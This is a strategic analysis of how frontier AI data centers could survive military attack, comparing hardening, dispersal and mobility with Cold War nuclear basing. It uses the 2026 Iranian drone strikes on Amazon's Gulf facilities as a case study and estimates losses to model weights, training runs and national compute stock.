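# Hardening, Dispersal and Mobility: How AI Compute Could Survive an Attack

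## What do hardening, dispersal and mobility mean, and why apply them to AI data centers?

Hardening, dispersal and mobility are ways to keep something valuable working after an enemy attacks it. Hardening makes a fixed site harder to destroy by burying it, armoring it or actively defending it. Dispersal divides a capability among many sites so that no single strike destroys much of it. Mobility means moving the capability so that an attacker does not know where to aim. Military planners worked out the merits of each during the Cold War, mostly for nuclear weapons, and the long American argument over where to put the MX missile was mainly about which of them to choose.

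This choice now applies to frontier compute, meaning the specialized chips that train and run the most capable AI models and the data centers that house them. Much of it sits in a few very large, fixed and visible places. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The important measure in such an attack is survivability, meaning how much of a capability remains afterward and how soon the rest returns.

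A large flaw in the nuclear comparison is that a missile must survive an attack to be used in retaliation, while a data center normally has no such use. In some respects, a data center is more like an industrial facility than a missile.

### What a frontier campus contains

A campus is one site holding one or more large AI data center buildings that share power, cooling and network links. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which covers 315 acres and has three buildings with room for hundreds of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI arithmetic). Each rack holds 72 GPUs, connected so closely that they operate as one giant chip. Fast network links join the racks, so the whole site can work on a single problem.

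Most of what surrounds the chips supplies them with power and data or keeps them cool. A separate building stores the data. Air cannot carry heat away fast enough from racks this dense, so pipes bring cold liquid into the servers and take hot water out to 172 fans, each 20 feet across. Electricity arrives through a substation, usually with diesel generators as backup, and fiber-optic cables link the campus to its users and to other sites. Chips cannot run without power and cooling, so an attack can stop a campus while leaving most of its chips intact. The outage then lasts until the supporting equipment is repaired, which may take much less time than getting new chips.

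The chips do two main kinds of work. One is training, in which a model processes text split into small units called tokens and predicts each next token. Software compares the prediction with the right answer and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which are stored as files and needed to run it. This repeats trillions of times. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume. The chips must constantly share results, so slow links leave them idle. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the Fairwater design packs them close together on two floors for this reason, although the company has also begun to connect distant campuses.

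Inference is running a trained model to do work. Different machines can answer different requests, so inference suits scattered sites far better than training does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, once estimated that training, experiments and inference each accounted for about a third of AI's power demand. Inference's share has probably grown since. An attack on one campus may therefore disrupt the training of a model, the research behind the next one, or the service that customers are using that day.

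### How large and how concentrated the sites are

The table lists the five largest known AI data centers by IT power, which is the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone. Epoch AI estimated the power figures at the end of November 2026. The last column converts each site's chips into the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used GPU, with the same peak speed.

| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100 equivalents) |
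|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and the five in the table account for 28 percent of that. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of global AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. If power is a fair guide to compute, the five campuses hold roughly an eighth of the world total. That is a large share for five sites, but an attacker who destroyed all of them would still leave most of the world's AI chips running.

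These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. A second source supports the order of magnitude for the largest, Colossus 2. Epoch AI assumes by default that operators outside the biggest cloud companies need 1.4 watts of total facility power at peak for each watt of IT power, which comes to about 1,740 megawatts for Colossus 2. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* puts the capacity of the gas plant that feeds the campus at about 1,775 megawatts by July 2026. The match is partly luck, because the plant figure predates the newest chips and a plant's capacity is not its output, but it is close enough to rule out a gross error.

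A 2026 article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars for the Modern War Institute at West Point overstates the power needs of a 100,000-GPU training cluster about a thousandfold, giving 150,000 megawatts where about 150 is meant. The printed figure would be more than thirteen times the peak demand of New York City. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* lists 200,000 GPUs and a planned 300 megawatts for the older Colossus 1 site, which is also 150 megawatts per 100,000 GPUs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a whole facility draws roughly twice what its chips do, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts.

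According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. The largest planned campus, Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, that would put about $86 billion in one place.

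Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. By another Epoch AI estimate, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips. These shares are a poor guide to how much compute one strike could reach, because each of the big owners spreads its chips over many sites. They also don't show which developers depend on which owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Anthropic pays SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites, so the loss of one of those sites could set back both companies.

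### Ways to survive an attack

Nuclear history has an example of every basic method, though not an equally good one.

- Harden: the United States housed its Minuteman missiles in buried concrete silos that only a close hit could destroy.
- Disperse: during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Strategic Air Command scattered B-47 bombers among dozens of airfields, some of them civilian.
- Move: the Soviet Union mounted its Topol missiles on heavy trucks that could leave their garrisons in a crisis.
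- Conceal: missile submarines hide in the open ocean, where an enemy cannot reliably find them.
- Defend actively: in 1975 the United States switched on Safeguard, a set of interceptor missiles in North Dakota meant to shoot down warheads aimed at nearby silos, and it shut the system down within months.
- Rebuild: Soviet engineers designed some silos that crews could in principle reload after a launch, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 banned systems for doing so rapidly.

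Rebuilding, or reconstitution, means restoring a capability after an attack by repair, replacement or new construction. It has the least precedent in nuclear strategy because planners expected the decisive part of a nuclear war to end before anyone could rebuild much. Concealment works very well for submarines but badly for large data centers. Epoch AI finds campuses in commercial satellite images by their cooling units, rows of generators and substations. It has more trouble finding sites under 100 megawatts, so dispersal might also provide some concealment, although a government with its own satellites and spies would presumably miss fewer of these sites.

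A little arithmetic shows how the methods differ. An aimpoint is a separate place an attacker must hit. Suppose a defender spreads capacity worth *V* equally over *n* aimpoints, and each takes *k* weapons costing *c* apiece. Destroying everything then costs the attacker *n* × *k* × *c*. Dividing that by *V* gives the exchange ratio, what an attacker spends compared with what the defender loses:

exchange ratio = (*n* × *k* × *c*) / *V*

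Hardening and active defense raise *k*, and dispersal raises *n*. Mobility and concealment force the attacker either to search or to hit empty places as well as occupied ones, which raises *n* without adding real sites.

Suppose, for illustration, that destroying a site costs the attacker $100 million. Destroying a one-gigawatt campus worth $38 billion would then cost the attacker $1 for every $380 of damage. If the same capacity were split equally among ten sites and nothing else changed, the attacker would spend $1 for every $38 of damage. Dispersal would make the attack ten times as expensive, but it would still cost far less than the damage it caused. For assets this expensive, cost alone is unlikely to deter a rich state. The attacker's supply of suitable weapons, the chance that the attack fails and the victim's likely response will usually matter more.

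Rebuilding does not appear in the formula because it changes how long a loss lasts. Capacity-months lost accounts for time by adding up the share of compute still missing each month until it is replaced. If an attack destroys 30 percent of a country's compute and nothing returns for a year, the loss is 0.30 × 12, or 3.6 capacity-months. If half of the destroyed share returns after six months and the rest at the end of the year, the loss falls to 2.7. A defender who restores the whole 30 percent after three months loses 0.9, less than the 1.8 lost by one whose hardening halves the initial damage but who needs a year to repair it.

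### First strikes, second strikes and deterrence

Nuclear planners wanted their weapons to survive an attack so that an enemy would see less to gain from launching one. A first strike aims to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them. A second strike is the retaliation, and a second-strike force consists of weapons that can survive a first strike and retaliate. If both sides have such a force, neither gains by attacking first when war seems possible, a condition called crisis stability.

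The exchange ratio shows how stability can fail. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and destroying a missile in its silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, a country would need 200 missiles to destroy the other's 100, so it cannot disarm its rival. If every missile carries ten, a country can destroy all 100 with 20 missiles and have 80 left. Each side then has a reason to fire first and knows that the other does too, which is dangerous even if neither wants a war.

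A country can deter an attack by threatening unacceptable harm in return, which is called deterrence by punishment, or by making the attack unlikely to achieve its aim, which is called deterrence by denial. Missile silos do both, because the missiles that survive can be used to retaliate. Concrete around a data center provides only denial, so any punishment has to come from the country's other forces. The threat of that punishment is a large part of what protects data centers on American or Chinese soil today. Vogt and Kollars judge that sites inside either country have some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

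### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

The difference in purpose changes how much has to survive. A handful of submarines can threaten a rival's cities, so a country may lose most of its nuclear weapons and still deter an attack. Compute, however, is useful roughly in proportion to how much of it runs and for how long. A developer left with a tenth of its chips has lost most of its ability to train a competitive model, even if the rest can keep the most urgent services running. Because training takes months or years, rebuilding becomes one of the main options, though it matters little for missiles.

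In a crisis, a government with vulnerable missiles may feel pressure to fire them before it loses them. A data center can't be used in a hurry in the same way, so exposed compute gives its owner little reason to attack. Its rival is the one tempted to attack, and that attack is more likely to be preventive than preemptive. A preventive attack stops a rival from growing stronger later, while a preemptive attack forestalls a strike thought imminent. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would use that exposure to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects.

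A missile can sit sealed in a silo for years, but a data center is useful only while it draws power, sheds heat and exchanges data. These constant needs make it much harder to bury, hide or move.

All of this favors the comparison with industry, and some recent strategic writing leans that way. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two rival nations that each try to build up their AI capacity and degrade the other's. The levers in the model are chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, which resemble the inputs a wartime planner would consider when bombing factories. The paper's own analogy, though, is to air power, with data centers in the role of airfields and aircraft carriers.

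That analogy fits better as armed forces come to rely on AI. In a 2026 court case over the turbines that power Colossus 2, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer declared that Grok, SpaceXAI's model, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security applications. A campus that runs models for commanders in wartime is closer to a command post than to a steel mill, so an enemy might want to hit it at the start of a war. The declaration is evidence that the Pentagon values such models, but not that American retaliation depends on them, and the industrial comparison remains the better starting point for most compute.

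Does a defender need to save the model weights (files that can be copied), a training run in progress, or the whole national stock of chips? Is the bombing of factories in past wars a better guide than the basing of missiles? Can anyone fortify a gigawatt campus, run frontier training across many smaller sites, or make compute mobile, and how many months would replacement take? The answers also affect rivals, who may find exposed campuses both tempting to strike and easy to count. States verify agreements partly through national technical means, which are their own satellites and sensors, and hiding chips from an attacker's satellites also hides them from an inspector's.

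## What happened when data centers were attacked in the 2026 Iran war?

In the first days of March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Later attacks shut down the whole Bahrain operation, and in September Amazon told customers that it could not recover any data they had stored only there. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* describes the March strikes as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime. The targets were mostly ordinary cloud sites, which store data and run websites, apps and business software. This makes the attacks an imperfect guide to how frontier campuses would fare, but they are the closest thing to a real test so far.

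### The attacks by date

The war began on February 28 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force, claimed the attacks on data centers. It had reason to exaggerate them, so it matters which attacks others confirmed.

- March 1 and 2: Objects struck an AWS site in the UAE and started a fire, according to an Amazon notice in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department cut the power, backup generators included. Amazon then confirmed direct drone hits on two UAE facilities and a near miss that damaged one in Bahrain, in a notice that Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces.
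- March 11: A missile hit a building of Bank Sepah in Tehran. The Jerusalem Post identified it as the data center of the bank, which pays most military salaries in Iran. Iran's military headquarters called it a bank branch and blamed Israel and the United States, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026). The same day Iran threatened Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, as Stratfor's *Iran Threatens Financial Institutions, Banks and Technology Companies* (2026) reported.
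- About March 23: Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again. Reuters broke the news, and w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) found no new entry on Amazon's public dashboard, which still showed an update from March 3.
- April 1: A strike hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain, one day after the Guards threatened American technology companies by name. Amazon declined to comment on it, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.
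- April 2: Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai. Vogt and Kollars, in their Modern War Institute article, treat the damage as fact, but neither they nor NDTV mention any confirmation from Oracle or Dubai.
- July 18 to 24: With the war under way again after a lull, the Guards announced on July 21 that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for this a day later. Satellite images then showed damage at two sites, in the towns of Askar and Zallaq, according to ICT Business. Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, a nonprofit that monitors wars, recorded strikes on Askar on July 18 and 21 and on Zallaq on July 24.

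OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* notes that the independent pictures of the July damage came from a European satellite with fairly low resolution. The pictures support the claim that Iran hit both sites, but not that it destroyed either.

It is also uncertain who fired the missile at Bank Sepah. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) attributes an attack on an Iranian data center to the United States, while NDTV says only that US or Israeli forces were "apparently" responsible, which is the safer claim.

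CNN also dates the initial attack on the Bahrain site to April 30, which is almost certainly a mistake. TechSpot says Amazon's last public update on Bahrain before the July strikes was on April 30. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) covered that update the same day and dated the damage to early March.

Sources also differ on a smaller point, the time of the first UAE strikes on March 1. NDTV and RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* both put them before dawn, but Amazon's notice gives the time as about 4:30 a.m. Pacific, which is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. The earlier time probably comes from misreading Pacific time as local. Amazon logged its first fault in Bahrain the next morning, so the many accounts that say all three facilities were damaged on March 1 are probably wrong.

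Counts of attacked data centers differ mainly because sources count different things. Amazon's figure of three covers its own facilities in early March. CNN's "at least five" covers data centers that either side attacked up to the start of August. Iran's target lists also differ in what they count. The Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region, while Vogt and Kollars refer to a declaration against eighteen companies.

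Iran's reasons for choosing these buildings are harder to establish. The Guards pointed to Amazon's work for the US military, and Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) largely accepts that explanation, arguing that Washington had made civilian AI infrastructure inseparable from its military operations. NDTV's article is more skeptical, citing researchers at the legal journal Just Security who noted that US rules keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases without special authorization to move it elsewhere. The US military does run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected it.

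NDTV's article suggests that Iran hit the sites because they were large, fragile and without air defenses of their own. That is plausible for March, but it explains July less well, when Iran fired on a cloud region that had already been offline for months. There was little service left to interrupt, so the aim was probably to punish Amazon and frighten other investors.

### Why the backup sites did not keep the service running

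AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones, which are physically separate sites with one or more data centers each. A business that runs its software in two zones should stay online when a fire or power cut shuts one down. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones back one another up and that customers are responsible for any backups farther away.

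Using multiple zones works very well as long as they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two in the same month is about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose instead that an enemy has a 1 percent chance of hitting one zone and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of hitting each of the others. The chance of losing at least two is then 75 in 10,000, about 25 times as high. Adding zones within range of the same enemy therefore helps much less than the first calculation suggests.

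The March strikes impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region almost at once. The third stayed up, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two. Banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery suffered. Amazon's engineers tried to get around the damage with software, for instance by changing the company's main storage service to run on what was left.

Amazon's Bahrain region failed more slowly. Only one zone lost power in March, and Amazon moved traffic to the others as planned. A second zone went down in April, before Amazon had repaired the first, and the entire region went offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). An attacker can therefore achieve the same effect as a simultaneous strike by hitting sites one at a time, faster than the owner can repair them.

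Amazon later acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, as InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports. Most customers restarted in more distant AWS regions, using backups or data they could still copy out. From the first days, Amazon had urged them to do this and recommended regions in the United States, Europe and Asia.

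### Six months of lengthening estimates

On the morning of March 2, Amazon expected the Bahrain recovery to take "many hours," but by that afternoon it expected "at least a day." On April 30, Amazon suspended billing and said repairs in Bahrain and the UAE would take several months. Its status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted that day, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*.

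On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic quotes both notices. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had stayed up in March. It promised news on the UAE "in the coming months" and a further update on Bahrain in early 2027.

If nothing in Bahrain returns before that update, the region will have had no capacity for about nine months. That is a loss of about nine capacity-months (100% of the region's capacity × 9 months), on top of the partial outage in March.

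The damage to Amazon's data centers was extensive, with weakened structures, broken power supplies and water from the firefighting. The war must also have slowed repairs, because Amazon's engineers needed safety checks and the cooperation of local authorities before they could start, and Iran attacked again in July. A shortage of money does not explain the delay, since Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). An owner repairing a similar building in peacetime could expect to finish sooner, so the Gulf outages are a poor guide to how long rebuilding generally takes.

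### Insurance and the planned Gulf campuses

CNN reported in August that data center insurance costs were rising sharply, but gave no figure. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were hesitant about their projects and that some insurers were uncomfortable with certain risks. According to MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf*, US presidential envoy Steve Witkoff said that the Gulf now carried a "risk premium" because of the threat to its data centers.

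The project with the most at stake is Stargate UAE, a planned AI complex in Abu Dhabi that could reach five gigawatts. Iran threatened in April to annihilate it. CNN's price of $500 billion looks much too high, since TechSpot gives $30 billion for a one-gigawatt facility and even five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, but no one had signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. The article summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation also published as Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The UAE was considering underground sites. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, notes that Reuters had reported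 a few days earlier that the country was revising its AI data center plan because of the attacks.

Some analysts think the pessimism went too far. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) said it was misguided to see the March strikes as the end of the region's ambitions. He argued against moving AI work elsewhere in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026), published on July 16, two days before Iran resumed its strikes on the Bahrain sites. Vogt and Kollars also found that large projects in Saudi Arabia and Oman were still receiving investment. So far the attacks seem to have delayed and changed the Gulf's plans without ending them. They may not be the only reason for the missing OpenAI lease.

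### How much of this applies to frontier AI

The physical damage is the evidence from these attacks that applies most directly to a frontier AI campus. Such a campus needs power and cooling at least as much as the Gulf sites did, and fire and water would ruin its GPUs as easily as ordinary servers. It is unclear how many of the chips would survive, because Amazon's notices don't include a count of the servers or AI chips it lost.

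A frontier AI developer would find it much harder to move its work after an attack than Amazon's customers did. They could leave because their software runs on common servers, which Amazon has in many other places. Very few other sites could hold a training run that fills a gigawatt campus, and those are normally busy. The developer could more easily protect its data, by storing copies of its model weights and checkpoints on another continent. In the position of Amazon's Bahrain customers, it might well keep its model but have too few machines to train the next one.

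The Gulf attacks are also weak evidence about how likely an attack on a data center campus in Texas or inland China is. The Gulf sites were within easy range of Iran, a regional power that the United States was already bombing, so the threat of American retaliation could do little more to deter it. An attack on a campus in Texas or inland China would require different weapons, or saboteurs, and could start a war between nuclear powers.

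It is much stronger evidence about a frontier campus in Abu Dhabi, which would face the same enemy and the same cheap drones. Air defense would help, but the UAE already had a lot of it. By March 23 its forces had engaged 1,789 drones, 352 ballistic missiles and 15 cruise missiles, according to a defense ministry count in Janes. Iran still hit two data centers there by the third day of the war.

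## What has to survive: the model weights, the training run or the national stock of compute?

The best way to protect frontier AI depends on which part of it has to survive. Storing copies far apart protects the model weights at almost no cost. A training run needs a recent checkpoint and enough chips elsewhere to continue. A country's total compute is harder to protect, because the country has to keep its data centers working or replace them quickly. A government that saved all its weight files but lost its data centers could lose most of its ability to use the models.

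### The model weights

Model weights are valuable but take up little space. Developers rarely disclose the size of their best models, but a model with 2 trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, would take up 4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, slow by data center standards, could send it to another continent in under an hour. A developer could keep copies in a dozen places, and an attacker would have to find all of them to erase the model, though each extra copy would also give spies another chance to steal it.

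Copies of the weights are useless without chips to run them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a 4-terabyte model takes 50 of them, with no room left for users' work. Serving many users takes many such groups. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents (AI systems that work through tasks on their own) at once, using frontier models. Destroying 30 percent of that memory would remove room for 10 to 51 million agents, however many copies of the weights survived.

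### The training run

A training run is harder to save because it is still in progress. Its checkpoint is larger than the finished weights because it also holds running averages that the software uses to adjust the weights. A common setup needs about 14 bytes per weight, or 28 terabytes for the same model. A fast link can still copy a checkpoint of that size to another site several times a day.

Large training runs break down often, so engineers have plenty of practice at resuming them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 21.9-day run in which 77 percent of the time went into progress the engineers kept, a measure called "goodput". The other five days went mostly to detecting failures, restarting, loading checkpoints and redoing lost work. After some fixes, goodput rose to 92 percent over the last fifth of the run.

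Larger training runs fail more often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails roughly every 13 seconds. The simulated system drops the failed chip's whole group and continues with the rest. Even so, only 40 percent of a cluster that size does useful work unless engineers divide the run among several loosely connected groups. Software that keeps a run going on fewer chips therefore already exists, but losing a small group is a much milder test than losing half a campus.

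An attack differs from these everyday failures mainly in how many chips it puts out of use and for how long. *Leto* (2026) cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. Restarting might also work after a strike that only cut a campus's power, once the power returned, but not after one that caused a fire. Some newer software, such as *ElasWave* (2025), avoids going back to a checkpoint by recovering from data in the machines' working memory. This doesn't work if the whole campus loses power, so the developer still needs a stored checkpoint, preferably at another site.

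After the restart, the main harm is delay. If the developer loses 40 percent of the compute for the run, the remaining work takes 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as long. If this happens on day 40 of a 100-day run, the remaining 60 days of work take 100 days, so the model is finished 40 days late. If the developer finds replacement chips after 30 days, the delay is only 12 days (40 percent of 30). The delay grows faster than the share of compute lost, and after an 80 percent loss the remaining work takes five times as long.

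This calculation assumes that engineers train the model the same way, only more slowly. Some recovery methods keep a run faster but make the model learn less well. *ElasWave* rejects them for frontier models because accuracy and reproducibility matter too much. The calculation also assumes that the surviving chips can work together. If the run's only campus is gone, the developer needs another large site or a way to train across several smaller ones.

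A company could realistically lose 40 percent of its compute in one attack. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had access to about 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. About 470,000 of them were at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, assuming, reasonably, that Anthropic was the campus's only major user. That is 39 percent of Anthropic's total, though uncertainty in the total means the share could be anywhere from 27 to 56 percent.

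Anthropic's dependence on New Carlisle has probably fallen since then, because it has rented a lot of compute elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions forecasts that Anthropic would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The campus's 1,037 megawatts would be about a fifth of that.

### What a developer could give up

A developer that loses chips can reassign others from less urgent work, so it matters what the chips normally do. Few of them train the models that the public sees. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, their estimates were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating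 synthetic training data and other research.

Spending on inference has been catching up with spending on research and training combined. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference compute, according to figures Epoch AI collected from press reports, and roughly $5 billion on research and training compute, according to Denain and Wu. Inference was therefore about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a roughly even split in 2025, while Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* uses 40 percent for inference. At Anthropic, research and training still took most of the compute budget in 2025.

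Estimates for the whole industry disagree more. Brookings quotes a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference." The consultancy McKinsey projected in December 2025 that inference would not overtake training until 2027, and a study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. Researchers constantly run models in their experiments, and this can be counted as inference because of the type of computation or as research because of its purpose. Many companies also run AI models without training any of their own, so the industry's inference share could well be higher than OpenAI's. For a leading developer, an inference share of about half is a reasonable working estimate.

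Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, of which 50 serve customers, 5 train the next release and 45 do other research. After losing 40 units, it could keep customer service and the training run at full capacity and still have 5 units for other research. The next release would arrive on time, but work on its successors would nearly stop.

That is close to a best case. Denain and Wu's shares are averages over a year, and a final run may need far more than 5 units while it is under way. Chips at scattered sites can't easily join that run. But some developers have prepared to move work around. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic uses to place its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD at different cloud companies. Anthropic built it partly to depend less on any one supplier, and it would be just as useful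 after an attack.

A developer would also have a financial reason to serve its customers before running experiments. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue. A company with bills that large can postpone experiments more easily than it can turn away customers.

### The national stock of compute

A government may care less about one company's model than about how much AI work the whole country can do. Capacity-months lost, which adds up the missing share month by month, suits that question. If an attack destroys 30 percent of a country's compute and the owners replace it evenly over 12 months, the missing share falls steadily from 30 percent to zero and averages 15 percent. The loss is

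0.3 × 12 / 2 = 1.8 capacity-months

or 1.8 months of the country's total output. An attack that destroyed half as much but took twice as long to repair would cost the same. The 12 months are only an assumption here, since real replacement times depend on the supply of chips, electrical equipment and buildings.

The measure treats the stock as fixed, but real stocks are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If a country's compute were growing at that rate and an attack destroyed 30 percent of it, the country would regain its old level in a little over three months, provided new chips kept arriving as planned. A year after the attack, it would have about 12 percent less compute than without the attack, even if nobody replaced the destroyed chips. Inference would recover sooner, in about two months, if capacity for running agents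 kept growing at that year's rate, a factor of 4.6.

This is reassuring for a country that only wants its services back. A country in a close race would find the 12 percent more worrying, because it would compare itself with an undamaged rival that had kept growing. The calculation also fails if the attacker hits the new sites' power supply or the flow of chips.

A strike on one site can hurt a company much more than its country. The New Carlisle chips made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, but only about 3 percent of the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. The five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of that total. The rest did other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media or running smaller companies' models. In an emergency, a government could try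 to redirect some of it to a developer that had lost compute, though the owners would object and many of the chips would be in the wrong place for a large training run.

This reserve may not last. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. By then, redirecting chips to a damaged developer would mostly mean taking them from its main competitor.

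### Staff, code and urgent work

Capacity-months count only chips, but some of what a country needs to build frontier AI takes longer to replace. Clancy and Naugle treat the supply of skilled workers as a separate limit on growth, which a country can raise only slowly and at high cost. They note that the few people who can design and train frontier models have attracted pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. These people usually work far from the campuses, so most strikes on compute would spare them.

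A loss of inference would slow the researchers as well as the customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, although people still set the priorities and judge the results. The research code, like the weights, is easy to copy. The knowledge of which experiments failed and why is harder to store, and much of it is probably only in the researchers' heads.

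The measure also leaves out timing. A country that lost all its compute for one week would lose less than a quarter of a capacity-month, compared with 1.8 in the example above. But losing it in the first week of a war could matter more than a year of slower research. Ma (2026), in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, worried about AI software failing or refusing to work in the middle of a fight. Michael was reacting to a dispute with Anthropic over its terms of use, but a destroyed data center would cause the same problem. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who argues in the article for more data centers, warns that a shortage of computing capacity "could be catastrophic." The article doesn't estimate how much compute the armed forces would need in a war.

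The most urgent tasks may need little compute. One rack of 72 GPUs, like those at Microsoft's Fairwater campus, has enough memory to run one copy of the 4-terabyte model. A military that needed a few thousand copies would need a few thousand racks, which is a lot to hide but much less than the national stock. Compute for these tasks is the part of frontier compute most like a missile force, because a small surviving share would be enough. That share would still have to be ready beforehand, with current weights, its own power and working links to the people who use it.

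A small reserve of compute could not maintain civilian AI services for everyone who uses them. OpenAI alone has around one billion users. A government would have to decide in advance which hospitals, banks or power companies should get the remaining capacity.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker also has to choose what to hit, and the choice depends on its aim. The table assumes that the developer keeps copies of its weights and checkpoints away from the campus.

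| Attacker's aim | Model weights | Training run | National stock of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
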